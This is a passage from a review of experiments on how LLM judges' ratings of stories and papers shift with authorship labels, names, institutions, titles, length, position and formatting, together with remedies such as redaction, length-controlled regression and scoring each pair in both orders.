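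The most recent evidence comes from scientific papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 conference submissions and changed only the section on how the authors had used AI. The six AI reviewers included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. None gave significantly lower ratings when the section stated that AI had polished the writing. All six gave lower ratings when it stated that AI had done all the work, by 0.27 to 0.37 points out of 10 for Sonnet and 0.43 to 0.52 for Argon. This matches the Dahl study, where a human co-author was enough to avoid most of the penalty. The results also suggest that the bias persists in current models, although nobody has yet shown this for fiction.

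A small penalty can decide whether a text near a cut-off is accepted. When the statement described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review, Sonnet's average rating fell by only 0.19 points. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4 percent of papers on Sonnet's ratings alone, then added the new statement to one accepted paper at a time. The share of these papers that were rejected was 18 percentage points higher than when they were simply reviewed again. An editor who only reads manuscripts above a certain score could miss good ones in the same way.

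Having the judge write more before it decides does not reliably reduce the label's effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash deducted 4.12 points for an AI-author label when it gave only a rating, but 0.51 points when it wrote a review first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), however, prompting judges to reason step by step made them follow the labels more.

### When authorship is legitimate evidence

So far this report has counted a change of verdict as an error, but many readers would say that it matters who wrote a story. Literary critics have long disagreed about this. Haverals and Martin cite Wimsatt and Beardsley's "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946) and Roland Barthes's "The Death of the Author" (1968) for the view that authorship should be irrelevant to interpretation. Other critics hold that readers always bring expectations to a text. Gérard Genette used the term "paratexts" for elements such as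 titles and authors' names, which shape those expectations before people start reading.

In practice, readers use what they know about the author. Haverals and Martin describe an experiment by Gibbs, Kushner and Mills (1991) in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed that a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. In another, by Pfaff and Gibbs (1997), readers understood satirical stories better when they knew what the author intended. This second result is hard to dismiss as prejudice, because the author's intention can change what a story means. The meaning of a story that praises a dictator depends on whether a loyal supporter or a satirist wrote it, and a reader who doesn't know which may misunderstand it.

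Knowing that a machine wrote a story can matter in a similar way. A first-person story about losing a child may move readers partly because they assume the author knows something about grief. If they feel cheated on learning that a language model wrote it, they haven't misjudged the prose, because they were also responding to what they believed about the author.

Whether a judge should use the label depends on the question, as it does with an author's name. The questionnaire in the Dahl study asks whether the story could win a literary prize and whether critics would consider it important. Juries and critics care who wrote a book, so a lower score for an AI author may be an accurate prediction. The questionnaire also asks whether the story is boring, and it is much harder to see why the label should change that answer when every word is the same.

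Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passages about as often as Queneau's, and in the second study they slightly preferred the machine-written ones. By their own assessment, then, the label gave them no reason to mark those passages down. The label could be useful evidence for a judge unsure of its own reading if machine-written stories were usually worse, which might be true of some stories but doesn't fit these experiments.

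A better defence of the penalty for an AI label is that some models rate machine-written stories too highly when they see no label, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the study by Tutone and colleagues. The penalty could bring such a judge closer to human opinion, but only by luck, because its size varies so much between judges. It would also lower the ratings of human-written stories falsely labelled as AI, and it would not affect machine-written stories without a label.

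Lowering ratings for disclosed AI use would also penalize honest authors. Leysen and colleagues point out that authors who expect a penalty have a reason to understate what the AI did. They argue that a reviewer who doubts AI work should check the evidence more closely, and that lowering the rating without checking is a bias. For a story, the equivalent would be to reread it for borrowed plots or stock phrases and mark it down only if they are there.

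The case for ignoring the label is strongest when the rating is about style. Sentence length, word choice, rhythm and obedience to a formal rule are properties of the words, so they are the same in two copies of a text. A style score that changes with a human or machine label is therefore wrong under at least one of the labels. Haverals and Martin give an example from the haiku exercise. When a machine-written poem had the human label, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred it to Wright's version for keeping more closely to the pattern of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, even though the machine-written poem had four lines and Wright's follows the pattern exactly.

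Some judgements that seem to be about style do need outside information. Slang that seems fresh in a story from 1950 may be imitation in one from 2025, so the date matters to a rating of originality. A writer's background may matter when judging whether a dialect such as Cockney is authentic. But a label that only distinguishes humans from machines is of little use even there, because most humans have never spoken that dialect.

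A prompt for rating style should therefore leave out the author, the date and any note on the use of AI. A magazine that publishes only human work can still reject machine-written stories, but it should do so under a separate rule, not through an unknown deduction from the prose score.

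## Author names, titles and file names

A byline can show whether a person or a machine wrote the story and whether the author is famous, and it may suggest the author's sex or nationality. People respond to names too, and experiments on human readers long predate language models.

### Poems and novels without their authors' names

In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students 13 poems by 13 poets, without the poets' names, and asked how good the poems were. Only 5 percent of the verdicts on Longfellow's poem were favourable. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, Simkin (2020) compared the verdicts with the number of web pages that mention each poet. Poems by more famous poets tended to get worse verdicts (rank correlation −0.71).

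This result depends heavily on which poems Richards picked. Simkin acknowledges that Richards may have chosen weak poems by the famous poets and strong ones by the unknown poets. The comparison also doesn't include readers who saw the same poems with the names attached, so it can't show how a name affects readers' judgments.

Simkin also collects hoaxes on publishers. In one, Ross (1982) retyped a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the National Book Award and sent it to 14 publishers and 13 agents under an invented name. None of them, including the original publisher, recognised it or thought it worth publishing. Similar hoaxes, including one that used Booker Prize-winning novels, had much the same result.

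These stories are weak evidence, because publishers reject nearly everything that unknown writers send them. Even a novel with a 1 in 20 chance of being accepted by each of 27 independent readers would be rejected by all of them a quarter of the time (0.95²⁷ = 0.25). Ross had no comparison group of publishers who received the same typescript under a well-known name. The hoaxes that reach the newspapers are also a biased sample, since newspapers have little reason to report that a publisher accepted a good novel.

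Unlike these cases, *A rose by any other name* (Bar-Hillel, Maharshak and colleagues, 2012) reports a controlled experiment. The researchers took eight lesser-known poems by four celebrated Israeli poets and wrote an imitation of each in 10 to 15 minutes. Then 281 students rated four poems each, under either the famous poets' names or invented ones. The researchers excluded anyone who recognised a real poem.

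Poems averaged 76 out of 100 with a famous name and 70 with an invented one. The canonical poems and the quickly written imitations both averaged 73. The names affected students with some background in literature as much as the others.

### The same document under six file names

A judge often receives a text as a file whose name may reveal who wrote it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, the economist Sergey Popov tested whether the file name affects the scores, using four documents he had written: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample answer to an exam question on Cournot's model of competition, and an extract from an unfinished popular book. None had been online before. He said they weren't very good, which left room for the scores to rise.

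Each document had six versions with identical text. One was called "Document", and the others added "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Three current models rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10 and returned only a number. Each model rated every version of each document 152 times, in separate conversations, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

Popov reports comparisons between groups of names. From these one can work out the average effect of each kind of name, compared with the plain file name:

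| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Judge's own model | The two rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

A person's name raised the average score from all three judges. Machine names lowered it for Sol and Argon but raised it for Sonnet. Popov concludes that Sonnet rates documents higher with a machine label than with a human one, but his human group for this test combined "Sergey" with the plain file name, which had the lowest scores. Sonnet's average was practically the same for the three machine names as for "Sergey" alone, so it seems to have given higher scores for any name, human or machine.

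Effects of 0.1 to 0.3 points are larger than they look on a 10-point scale, because every rating in the experiment fell between 2.5 and 6.8. The effects on single documents were also larger. The biggest gap between two names on the same document was 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Argon and 0.85 for Sonnet, all on the book extract. Sonnet's gap is nearly half the 1.9 points between its average scores for the best and worst documents.

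### Why a zero average can hide bias

The same change of name also raised the scores of some documents and lowered the scores of others. The next table shows how many points each document gained or lost when "Chen" replaced "Sergey".

| Judge | Assignment | Book | Chess | Cournot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.07 | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.21 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.22 | −0.05 |
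| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.11 | −0.35 | +0.01 | +0.24 | −0.05 |

On average, the name Chen lowers a writer's score little, if at all. But with Argon, a writer called Chen would lose 0.35 points on the book extract and gain 0.24 on the exam answer. An editor decides on one manuscript at a time, so a higher score for someone else's exam answer doesn't help the book's author.

Popov therefore splits the effect of a name into a persistent part, which is its average effect across all documents, and a document-specific part, which is what remains for each document after subtracting that average. For Argon, the persistent part of replacing Sergey with Chen is −0.05, so the document-specific parts are about −0.30 for the book and +0.29 for the exam answer.

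He compares the two parts by how much each varies across all the names. For Sonnet, the persistent part had a standard deviation of 0.11 and the document-specific part 0.22. The persistent share of the variance is therefore 0.11² / (0.11² + 0.22²), or about 20 percent (19 percent from the unrounded figures). It was 57 percent for Sol and 62 percent for Argon. Subtracting Sonnet's average bonus for each name would thus leave about four fifths of the variance.

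Four documents are too few to estimate these shares reliably, however many times the models rate them. The 152 repetitions measure precisely how Sonnet treats these four texts but are little help in predicting how it would treat a fifth. For example, Popov gives the average effect of a rival's name on Sonnet as 0.279, with a standard error of 0.015. The effects on the four documents were −0.11, +0.52, +0.77 and −0.07. If one treats the documents as a sample of all those Sonnet might rate, the standard error is about 0.22, and the true average could easily be zero.

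His second experiment largely fixes this by using 90 texts, which the three model families wrote from 30 briefs and which include academic texts, general essays and reports. He added two file names, "v2" and "from Catherine", and collected 12 ratings of each version from each judge, 25,920 in all. The persistent share was 64 percent for Sol, 18 percent for Sonnet and 63 percent for Argon, very close to the first results, with much narrower margins of error. The document-specific part is therefore not peculiar to four odd documents by one economist.

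This time all three judges, including Sonnet, scored the same texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a machine's name than under a person's. The writing often affected the score more than the name did. With the plain file name, Argon rated texts by its own model family 0.55 points higher than the texts' general quality and Argon's usual severity would predict. Sol rated its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Sonnet rated its own family's 0.28 points lower. Putting the judge's own name on its family's texts instead of a rival's name added only 0.02 points for Sol and Sonnet and 0.16 for Argon.

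The way a text reaches the model may also matter. The service Popov used removed the names of uploaded files, so in the main experiments he pasted the file name into the prompt along with the text. Sonnet then gave the exam answer an average of 3.56 under the plain file name and 4.25 under Claude's, a difference of +0.69 points. When he pasted the same material into Claude's own software, the averages were 5.57 and 5.58 (+0.01), and when he uploaded it there as a file, they were 4.77 and 4.49 (−0.28).

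This was a side test with one model and one document, and the software around the model changed along with the method of delivery. Still, the plain version's score differed by two points between the two pasted runs, much more than any name changed it. A researcher who tests a judge through one interface can't assume that an editor who uploads manuscripts through another will get the same scores or the same bias.

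### Famous names and prestigious institutions

"Sergey" and "Chen" are names without a reputation. Most experiments that test the effect of reputation use scientific papers, and there it influences human referees too. Popov cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees rated the same paper higher for novelty, relevance and clarity when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) comes closest to swapping famous and unknown names. It used over 1,000 economics papers and varied the author's name and institution at random. The table shows how much each one changed the judges' "top 5 journal" rating, compared with a blind submission.

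| Name or institution | GPT | Claude | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top male economists | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Top female economists | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Random men | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random women | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

For three of the four models, a famous name raised ratings much more than a random one. Famous names hardly changed Claude's ratings, but it still rated papers from MIT higher. So a judge that passes a test that uses names may still fail one that uses another sign of status. The rating also covers a paper's prospects at a leading journal, and an author's fame may be a fair predictor of those.

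In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four older models rate abstracts from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. In one experiment they added the name of a famous researcher to each abstract. In two others they added an invented CV for the real first author, either impressive or weak. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than impressive CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected overall, perhaps because it knew less about researchers and institutions.

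Two features of the design probably exaggerate these effects. First, many abstracts already had top marks, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for rises among the lowest-scoring tenth and for falls among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average after any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one. Second, they compared famous names with no name, and in Popov's experiment even adding the name "Sergey" raised scores. Comparing famous names with an unknown name on the same abstracts would have been better.

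An author's institution has a more consistent effect than the author's name. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) changed the authors' affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history, and found a strong bias in favour of highly ranked institutions. Popov reports that Rospocher (2026) also found that an author's publication record, citation record and institutional rank affect a judge's decisions.

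The bias may affect a judge's decision without affecting its score. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), the judge recommended rejecting papers from low-prestige institutions more often than papers from prestigious ones, though it gave both groups nearly the same quality scores. A publisher who checks only the scores for bias would miss this.

Some judges ignore prestige. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average score of 7.43 without author details, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with obscure ones. A second open model's scores, Pixtral-Large's, changed just as little, and author details made neither model better or worse at finding errors. Ignoring prestige didn't make Qwen a good judge, though. When it acted as editor, with the reviews and the full paper, it agreed with the venue's real decision 60.6 percent of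 the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average review score of at least 6.

### Gender and nationality

An author's gender usually has a small effect by comparison. For the economics papers, scores under random male and random female names differed by less than 0.03 points for every model. Famous men's names scored 0.05 to 0.10 points higher than famous women's, but this gap may reflect differences in fame rather than gender. An earlier abstract of *Justice in Judgment* also describes gender preferences as subtle, but warns that they could add up over time.

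Names that suggest a nationality had little effect on average scores in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Across four models, scores averaged 7.63 with Arabic names, 7.61 with Latino names and 7.54 with Anglo names, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a prestigious institution added 0.19 points and an institution in a developed country added 0.13. The paper suggests that developers have trained models to suppress ethnic bias when they see names. If so, the training may not cover other cues to ethnicity, such as a university in Ecuador.

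Stating the nationality can have a stronger effect. The University of Zurich describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025) in which four models assessed statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccine mandates and geopolitics. In 192,000 assessments, the bias appeared only when the prompt gave a source, such as a person of a certain nationality. Popov reports that the bias was against sources described as Chinese. In his own test, "Chen" lost very little on average, but a surname is a weaker cue than a stated nationality, and his subject, junior chess in Wales, has no bearing on geopolitics.

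All these results are averages over many texts. As with "Chen", a null result for gender or ethnicity therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge rated a particular manuscript fairly.

### The style of a title

Titles are harder to study than names because the title of a work also describes it. In *TitleTrap*, Du (2025) had a language model write 100 abstracts of imaginary computer science papers, each with three titles. The first title had a coined name and a colon, as in "ImageFusion: Integrating Multi-Source Data for Enhanced Perception". The second was a plain description of the same content, and the third was a question. GPT-4o and Claude rated clarity, originality and significance from 1 to 5 and chose the strongest title.

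When the models saw the abstract, Claude chose the title with the colon every time and GPT-4o chose it 99 percent of the time. When they saw only the titles, Claude chose it 73 percent of the time and GPT-4o 66 percent. The plain title had the lowest average scores, below the title phrased as a question.

Du takes this as evidence that the style of a title alone can shift a paper's score. But the prompt showed the judge all three titles together and told it to "Rate each title", so the ratings are of the titles, not the research. A reader may reasonably prefer a snappy title without thinking better of the paper. The colon title is also option A throughout the published materials, so some of its advantage could come from its position.

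The titles may also have differed in the information they gave. In one sample answer, a judge marks down the plain title for omitting the model's name, which the instructions for writing the titles required. A cleaner test would show the judge one title per conversation and ask it to rate only the abstract.

### What is missing for fiction

No one appears to have published an experiment in which an LLM judge rated the same stories under famous and unknown authors' names, or under different titles. Bar-Hillel and colleagues did this in 2012 with poems and human judges.

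Haverals and Martin provide the closest evidence on literary texts. Their models responded to Queneau's name about as strongly as to a plain human label. But the labels always contrasted a human with a machine, so we can't tell from them how the models would rate text under Queneau's name compared with an unknown human writer's. Chae and colleagues note that the judges tested by Marioriyad and colleagues ranked work labelled as an expert's above work labelled simply as human, which suggests that status also affects how judges rank human authors.

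*Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a post on the blog Antipodes, recommends an informal test for fiction, which involves giving a model a piece of writing and saying that the publisher has published its author many times before. The blogger calls the resulting problem "The Gap" and also says that a model overrates writing that appears to be the user's own. Both claims are plausible, but a blogger's prompt is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment on a large set of stories.

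A name could affect ratings of fiction more than the results for papers suggest, because a story gives a judge less to check. *Beyond the Score*, a 2026 conference paper on 652 pieces of writing by adolescents, found that demographic details changed the models' criteria as well as their scores. The models often gave more weight to formal structure and less to emotional depth or cultural expression. Something similar could happen with stories, where a judge has to decide how much to value each of those qualities.

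The effect could also be smaller for fiction than for papers. A novelist's name creates expectations about style, so a judge may disregard Kafka's name on a cheerful seaside romance as implausible, whereas almost any competent economics paper could plausibly have come from MIT. A full story also gives the judge much more text than an abstract does, which might weaken the influence of one line at the top. Much of the evidence on papers concerns institutions, which have no exact equivalent in fiction. The nearest are prizes, publishers and magazines, and a magazine's name might matter more than the author's.

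Some cues also have a legitimate use in fiction that they lack in science. Kafka chose the title "A Hunger Artist" as part of the story. Readers learn from it that the hero regards his fasting as an art, and it would be odd to call a judge biased for noticing this. A judge has no such reason to consider a file name like "submission_final_v2", which isn't part of the story.

### Removing names and telling the judge to ignore them

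Removing an author's name from the title page may not be enough to keep it from influencing the judge, because the name may also appear in the file name, the page headers, the copyright line, a biographical note or the document's hidden properties. Popov converted his documents to a plain text format partly because more elaborate formats carry more hidden information. He suggests scrambling any metadata before the judge sees it. Replacing file names with numbers would serve the same purpose.

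The editor has to remove the names from every story. Popov's judges generally scored a document lower under a plain file name than under a person's name, so removing the names from only some stories would put those at a disadvantage. Removing them all prevents this, even if it lowers every score slightly.

Redaction is less effective when the judge can work out who the author is. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models only the titles and abstracts of papers that appeared after the models were trained. The models narrowed the field to a small set of plausible authors more efficiently than people did. Fable 5.2 could also name who wrote new stories when the writer was well known, but seldom when the writer was unknown, so redaction hides unknown writers better than well-known ones.

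Popov also suggests averaging several ratings from several models. Repeating the rating with one model removes only random variation, because the name appears every time. Averaging across models helps when some are biased upward and others downward. In his first experiment, the effects of the machine names nearly cancel out across the three judges, leaving about +0.02 points. The human names raise the ratings from all three judges, so an average bonus of about 0.13 points remains.

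The easiest remedy would be to leave the name in place and tell the judge to ignore it. Popov, Du, and Sajeva and Merialdo did not test such an instruction. Wang and Zhou told their judge to disregard any prior information about authors, but they did not run a version without that instruction, so its effect is unknown.

Research on people gives some reason to doubt that telling a judge to ignore the author's name will work. In a second study, Bar-Hillel and colleagues asked whether readers knowingly add points for a famous poet, perhaps to seem cultivated. They concluded that readers don't, and that the name makes the poem seem better without their being aware of it. If a name similarly changes how a language model assesses prose, an instruction to ignore the name may not undo the effect. The judges in the labelling experiments behaved as if the label had changed their assessment in this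 way, praising or faulting the same invented words depending on the label.

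## Length, order and formatting

Even without a title or an author's name, a story's length and formatting can change a judge's verdict, and so can the order of the stories when the judge compares two. Length is the hardest to deal with, because a longer story may really be better.

### When a preference for length is a fault

A rule that always picked the longer story would have chosen the one with more upvotes in 65.25 percent of the pairs of Reddit stories that Fein and colleagues first collected for LitBench.

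The readers may have been right. Another 500 words give a writer room for a second character or a slower approach to the ending. Or careful writers may produce stories that are both longer and better, so that length correlates with quality without adding to it. A judge is at fault only if it favours the longer story by more than the content deserves.

*Penalizing Length* (2025) examines automatic measures of translation quality that have the opposite fault and give long texts lower scores. It tests the effect of adding correct content separately from the effect of using more words for the same content, and a study of fiction has to make the same distinction.

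### Balanced pairs and matched pairs

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which is not about stories, uses a simple measure of length bias. The measure is the judge's accuracy on pairs where the better text is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs where the better text is shorter. A judge that ignores length should score about zero if the two sets of pairs are equally hard.

Fein and colleagues balanced LitBench by removing pairs until the preferred story was shorter as often as it was longer, for length differences of every size. Always picking the longer story therefore scores 50 percent. But balancing the pairs doesn't make the judge less biased toward length. A small model they trained on unbalanced pairs scored about 70 percent on the balanced test, although it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

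For example, suppose a judge is right on 90 percent of the pairs where the better story is longer and 50 percent of those where it is shorter, a length bias of 40 points. Its accuracy would be 0.6525 × 90 + 0.3475 × 50, or about 76 percent, on the original mix and (90 + 50) / 2 = 70 percent on balanced pairs. Balancing stops the bias from raising the judge's accuracy, but the overall accuracy still doesn't show the bias. LitBench's table of judges gives only their overall accuracy.

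Matching is stricter, because both texts in each pair have nearly the same length. Chen and colleagues used 263 matched pairs of creative writing, which included poems and advertising as well as fiction. Professional evaluators had rated the texts after eight hours of training. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 picked the preferred text only 53 percent of the time, which is within chance for a sample of this size. The lack of a length difference can't be the whole reason for the low figure, since the best judges do much better on LitBench, where choosing the longer text doesn't help either. The matched pairs were also free of grammatical and factual errors, so the judge had fewer easy clues.

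In two experiments on stories, controlling for length made little difference. *PREFINE* (2025), which adapts stories to a particular reader's taste, separately analyzed pairs of stories that differed in length by at most 10 tokens and concluded that length had little effect on the judge's preferences. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 score only stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words. GPT-5.2's stories averaged 84.3 out of 100, compared with 78.6 for stories from *The New Yorker* and 60.9 and 45.8 for two collections of amateur stories. So the judge didn't score GPT-5.2's stories above *The New Yorker*'s just because they were longer.

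Only 53 of the 261 *New Yorker* stories fell within the narrow range, and they may not be typical of the magazine.

### Padding a text and cutting it short

An experimenter can change the length of one text instead of looking for texts of equal length. Soumik (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges*, using answers to general questions, not stories. He had a model expand each of 50 answers to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. He also cut 25 thorough answers to roughly 40 percent of their length. A judge that rates answers by their content should not prefer the padded answers to the originals, but it should prefer the complete answers to the cut ones.

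The table shows the share of verdicts that favored the padded answer minus the share that favored the original, and how often each judge preferred the complete answer to the cut one.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Preferred the complete answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | not given separately (88–100) |
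| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96 |

The results for cut answers show that all five judges could recognise missing content. Three of them also favoured padding. Claude leaned the other way, but its −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs, which could be chance. These models are old and differ this much from one another, so their results are little help in predicting what a newer judge would do, and anyone who uses a judge has to test that particular one.

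Padding should be judged differently in fiction than in factual answers. Harmless elaboration perhaps makes a factual answer no worse, but a scene that explains three times why the heroine is sad is worse than one that lets the reader work it out. A good judge of fiction should therefore prefer the original, and even rating the two versions equal would be lenient towards the padded one. Tests that shorten the text also need more care with fiction. Cutting off the last 60 percent of a story removes the ending, which almost any judge would notice. Removing one scene on which the ending depends would better test whether the judge values what the extra length contributes.

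### Removing length by regression

When researchers already have verdicts on texts of different lengths, they can estimate how strongly the judge's preference correlates with length and subtract that part. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the length-controlled win rate, a 2024 method of this kind for chatbot answers. The method made scores harder to inflate with wordy answers and brought them closer to a ranking based on human votes.

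In an invented example, two models, X and Y, write stories from the same 1,000 prompts, and a judge picks the better story in each pair.

| Length of X's story compared with Y's | Pairs | Judge prefers X (%) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words longer | 800 | 70 | 0.85 |
| The same | 100 | 56 | 0.24 |
| 300 words shorter | 100 | 41 | −0.36 |

X wins 560 + 56 + 41 = 657 pairs, or 66 percent. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share for X divided by the share for Y, and they rise by about 0.6 with every 300 words. The regression is then

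log-odds that the judge prefers X = 0.24 + 0.2 × *d*

where *d* is the difference in length in hundreds of words. Setting *d* to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, 56 percent. X's lead shrinks from 16 points to 6.

That correction treats the whole effect of length as bias, which removes too much if readers also prefer the longer stories. Suppose the same regression on human readers' choices gives 0.12 per 100 words. The judge's excess is then 0.08, and removing only that excess changes the three percentages to 65, 56 and 47, for an overall win rate of 62 percent. This estimates how X would do, at the lengths it actually writes, with a judge that valued length as readers do, while 56 percent estimates how it would do if both models wrote equally long stories. Someone choosing a model to write stories probably wants the 62 percent figure, but calculating it requires choices from human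 readers.

Regression also could not separate the effect of length from the quality of X's writing if X's stories were always 300 words longer. And if stories run longer when the writer has a better idea, the coefficient for length will include some of the value of the idea. Padding avoids this problem because the experimenter, not the writer, decides which version is longer.

### What story benchmarks do about length

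EQ-Bench Creative Writing is a widely used ranking in which Claude Sonnet compares models' stories. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the benchmark includes measures against length bias, position bias and others. According to *Spoiler Alert*, the benchmark cuts texts off at 4,000 characters. The judge's prompt, which *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reprints, states that some texts may be incomplete and that the judge should not penalise this.

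Four thousand characters is roughly 700 words of English. The 320 stories that *Spoiler Alert* took from the ten top-ranked models had a median length of 1,102 words, so a cut at that point would remove the last third of a typical story. The judge would then compare only how well models begin stories. That seems a serious drawback, even if it makes the lengths equal, because much of a short story can depend on its last page.

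Lech Mazur's writing benchmark sets a length range instead, so every story is complete. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a first version with stories of about 400 to 500 words. Mazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4* documents the fourth version, which requires 600 to 800 words and checks the count. This controls length better than the cut in EQ-Bench, but the ranking only shows which models write very short stories well.

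FictionBench relies on an instruction in its prompt telling the judge that longer, over-complicated stories aren't necessarily better. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) use it in *Rubric Curriculum RL* to evaluate a model they trained to write fiction. The trained model beat its original version in 73.9 percent of FictionBench comparisons and 70.5 percent of comparisons by human readers. The judge evidently didn't go badly wrong here, but without results from a prompt that omits the instruction, we can't tell whether the instruction helped.

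WebNovelBench's rubric itself may reward length. Lin and colleagues define one quality partly by the number of devices such as metaphor, and another by the frequency of sensory descriptions. A judge that counts these will find more in a longer chapter. The benchmark limits models to 4,096 tokens, but a model that stops at 1,500 could still lose points for writing less.

### Which story comes first

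In the label swap by Marioriyad and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first story in 70 percent of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 72 percent, averaged over the two ways of assigning the human and machine labels. Both judges strongly preferred the first position, unless the better story happened to come first in most of the pairs.

General results on order vary widely with the test. Soumik showed his five judges two identical answers and found almost no preference for either position, at most 0.04 on the same scale as the figures for padding. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used different answers to the same question. Reversing their order changed the verdict on which was better in 25.3 percent of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 percent for Qwen3-4B and 76.2 percent for Llama 3 8B. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their verdicts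 on nearly a quarter of the difficult pairs, in which the same model had written both answers.

These findings are compatible. Soumik's judges could call a tie when the two texts were identical, but order has more influence when the texts differ and neither is clearly better. Similarly, *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that position mattered more when two summaries were more alike, using news and how-to summaries of about 100 words. The larger models tested (up to 12 billion parameters) tended to choose the last summary, and the smaller ones the first. Order therefore matters most when an editor asks a judge to choose between two good stories.

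The usual remedy is to have the judge compare every pair in both orders. Suppose it does this for 100 pairs of stories, and we know which story readers preferred in each pair.

| Judge's choice in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The readers' favourite both times | 60 |
| The other story both times | 15 |
| Whichever story came first | 20 |
| Whichever story came last | 5 |

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories in both orders and is right both times on 60 pairs, wrong both times on 15, and inconsistent on 25. Averaging accuracy over the two orders gives 60 + 25/2 = 72.5 percent, because the judge is right once in each inconsistent pair. Fein and colleagues calculate LitBench scores this way, and *EnGRICH* (2026) still does, with 4,960 verdicts on the 2,480 pairs. Counting only consistent verdicts gives 60/75 = 80 percent. Treating inconsistent pairs as ties, and counting ties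 as wrong, gives 60 percent. A published accuracy therefore means little unless the scoring rule is known.

Counting only consistent verdicts discards a quarter of the pairs, mostly close ones, so the 80 percent applies to an easier set of stories than the researcher started with. The rule can also discard correct verdicts. Soumik found that treating inconsistent verdicts as ties lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the right answers from 83.5 to 76.0 percent on a general set of tricky questions where one answer is clearly better.

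A better prompt can reduce the number of ties. On ordinary chatbot questions, 32.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's results were ties after swapping the order of the answers. With a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, this fell to 12.5 percent, and agreement with human preferences rose.

A consistent judge can still have other biases. For example, a judge that always picks the longer story gives the same verdict in both orders. Discarding inconsistent verdicts could even increase the influence of length, if the remaining pairs are the ones that differ most in length.

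### Formatting

The evidence on formatting comes from general answers. Soumik gave judges the same content once as plain prose and once with Markdown, which marks headings, bold type and lists. On his scale from −1 to 1, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. This preference was larger than the effect of position for every judge, and larger than the effect of padding for every judge except Llama.

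Some preference for headings and lists might be reasonable, since they can make an answer easier to read, but four of the five judges preferred them much more than two people did. On 30 of the pairs, these judges chose the Markdown version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while the two people chose it 57 percent of the time on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference, but it remained large, at 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude.

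Rankings based on human votes correct for formatting too. LMSYS (2024) added a version of its Chatbot Arena ranking that controls for length and for the number of headings, bold passages and list items. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar controls, plus one for loading time.

Formatting probably affects ratings of fiction less than ratings of other writing, because stories rarely contain bulleted lists. It could still reveal where a story came from. Chat models sometimes put a title in bold above a story, while plain-text files from Project Gutenberg often break every line at a fixed width and mark italics with underscores. Converting all the stories to one plain format removes these differences and takes little effort. The conversion should keep anything that belongs to the work, such as the numerals that divide "The Metamorphosis" into three parts.

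### Effects on text-only and title-only ratings

Stories in a text-only condition differ in length and perhaps in format, while title-only prompts are all about equally short and look much the same. Length and formatting can therefore affect the two sets of scores differently, although a judge given only a title may still remember that a famous work is long. Order plays no part in SAGE, where the judge scored one story at a time.

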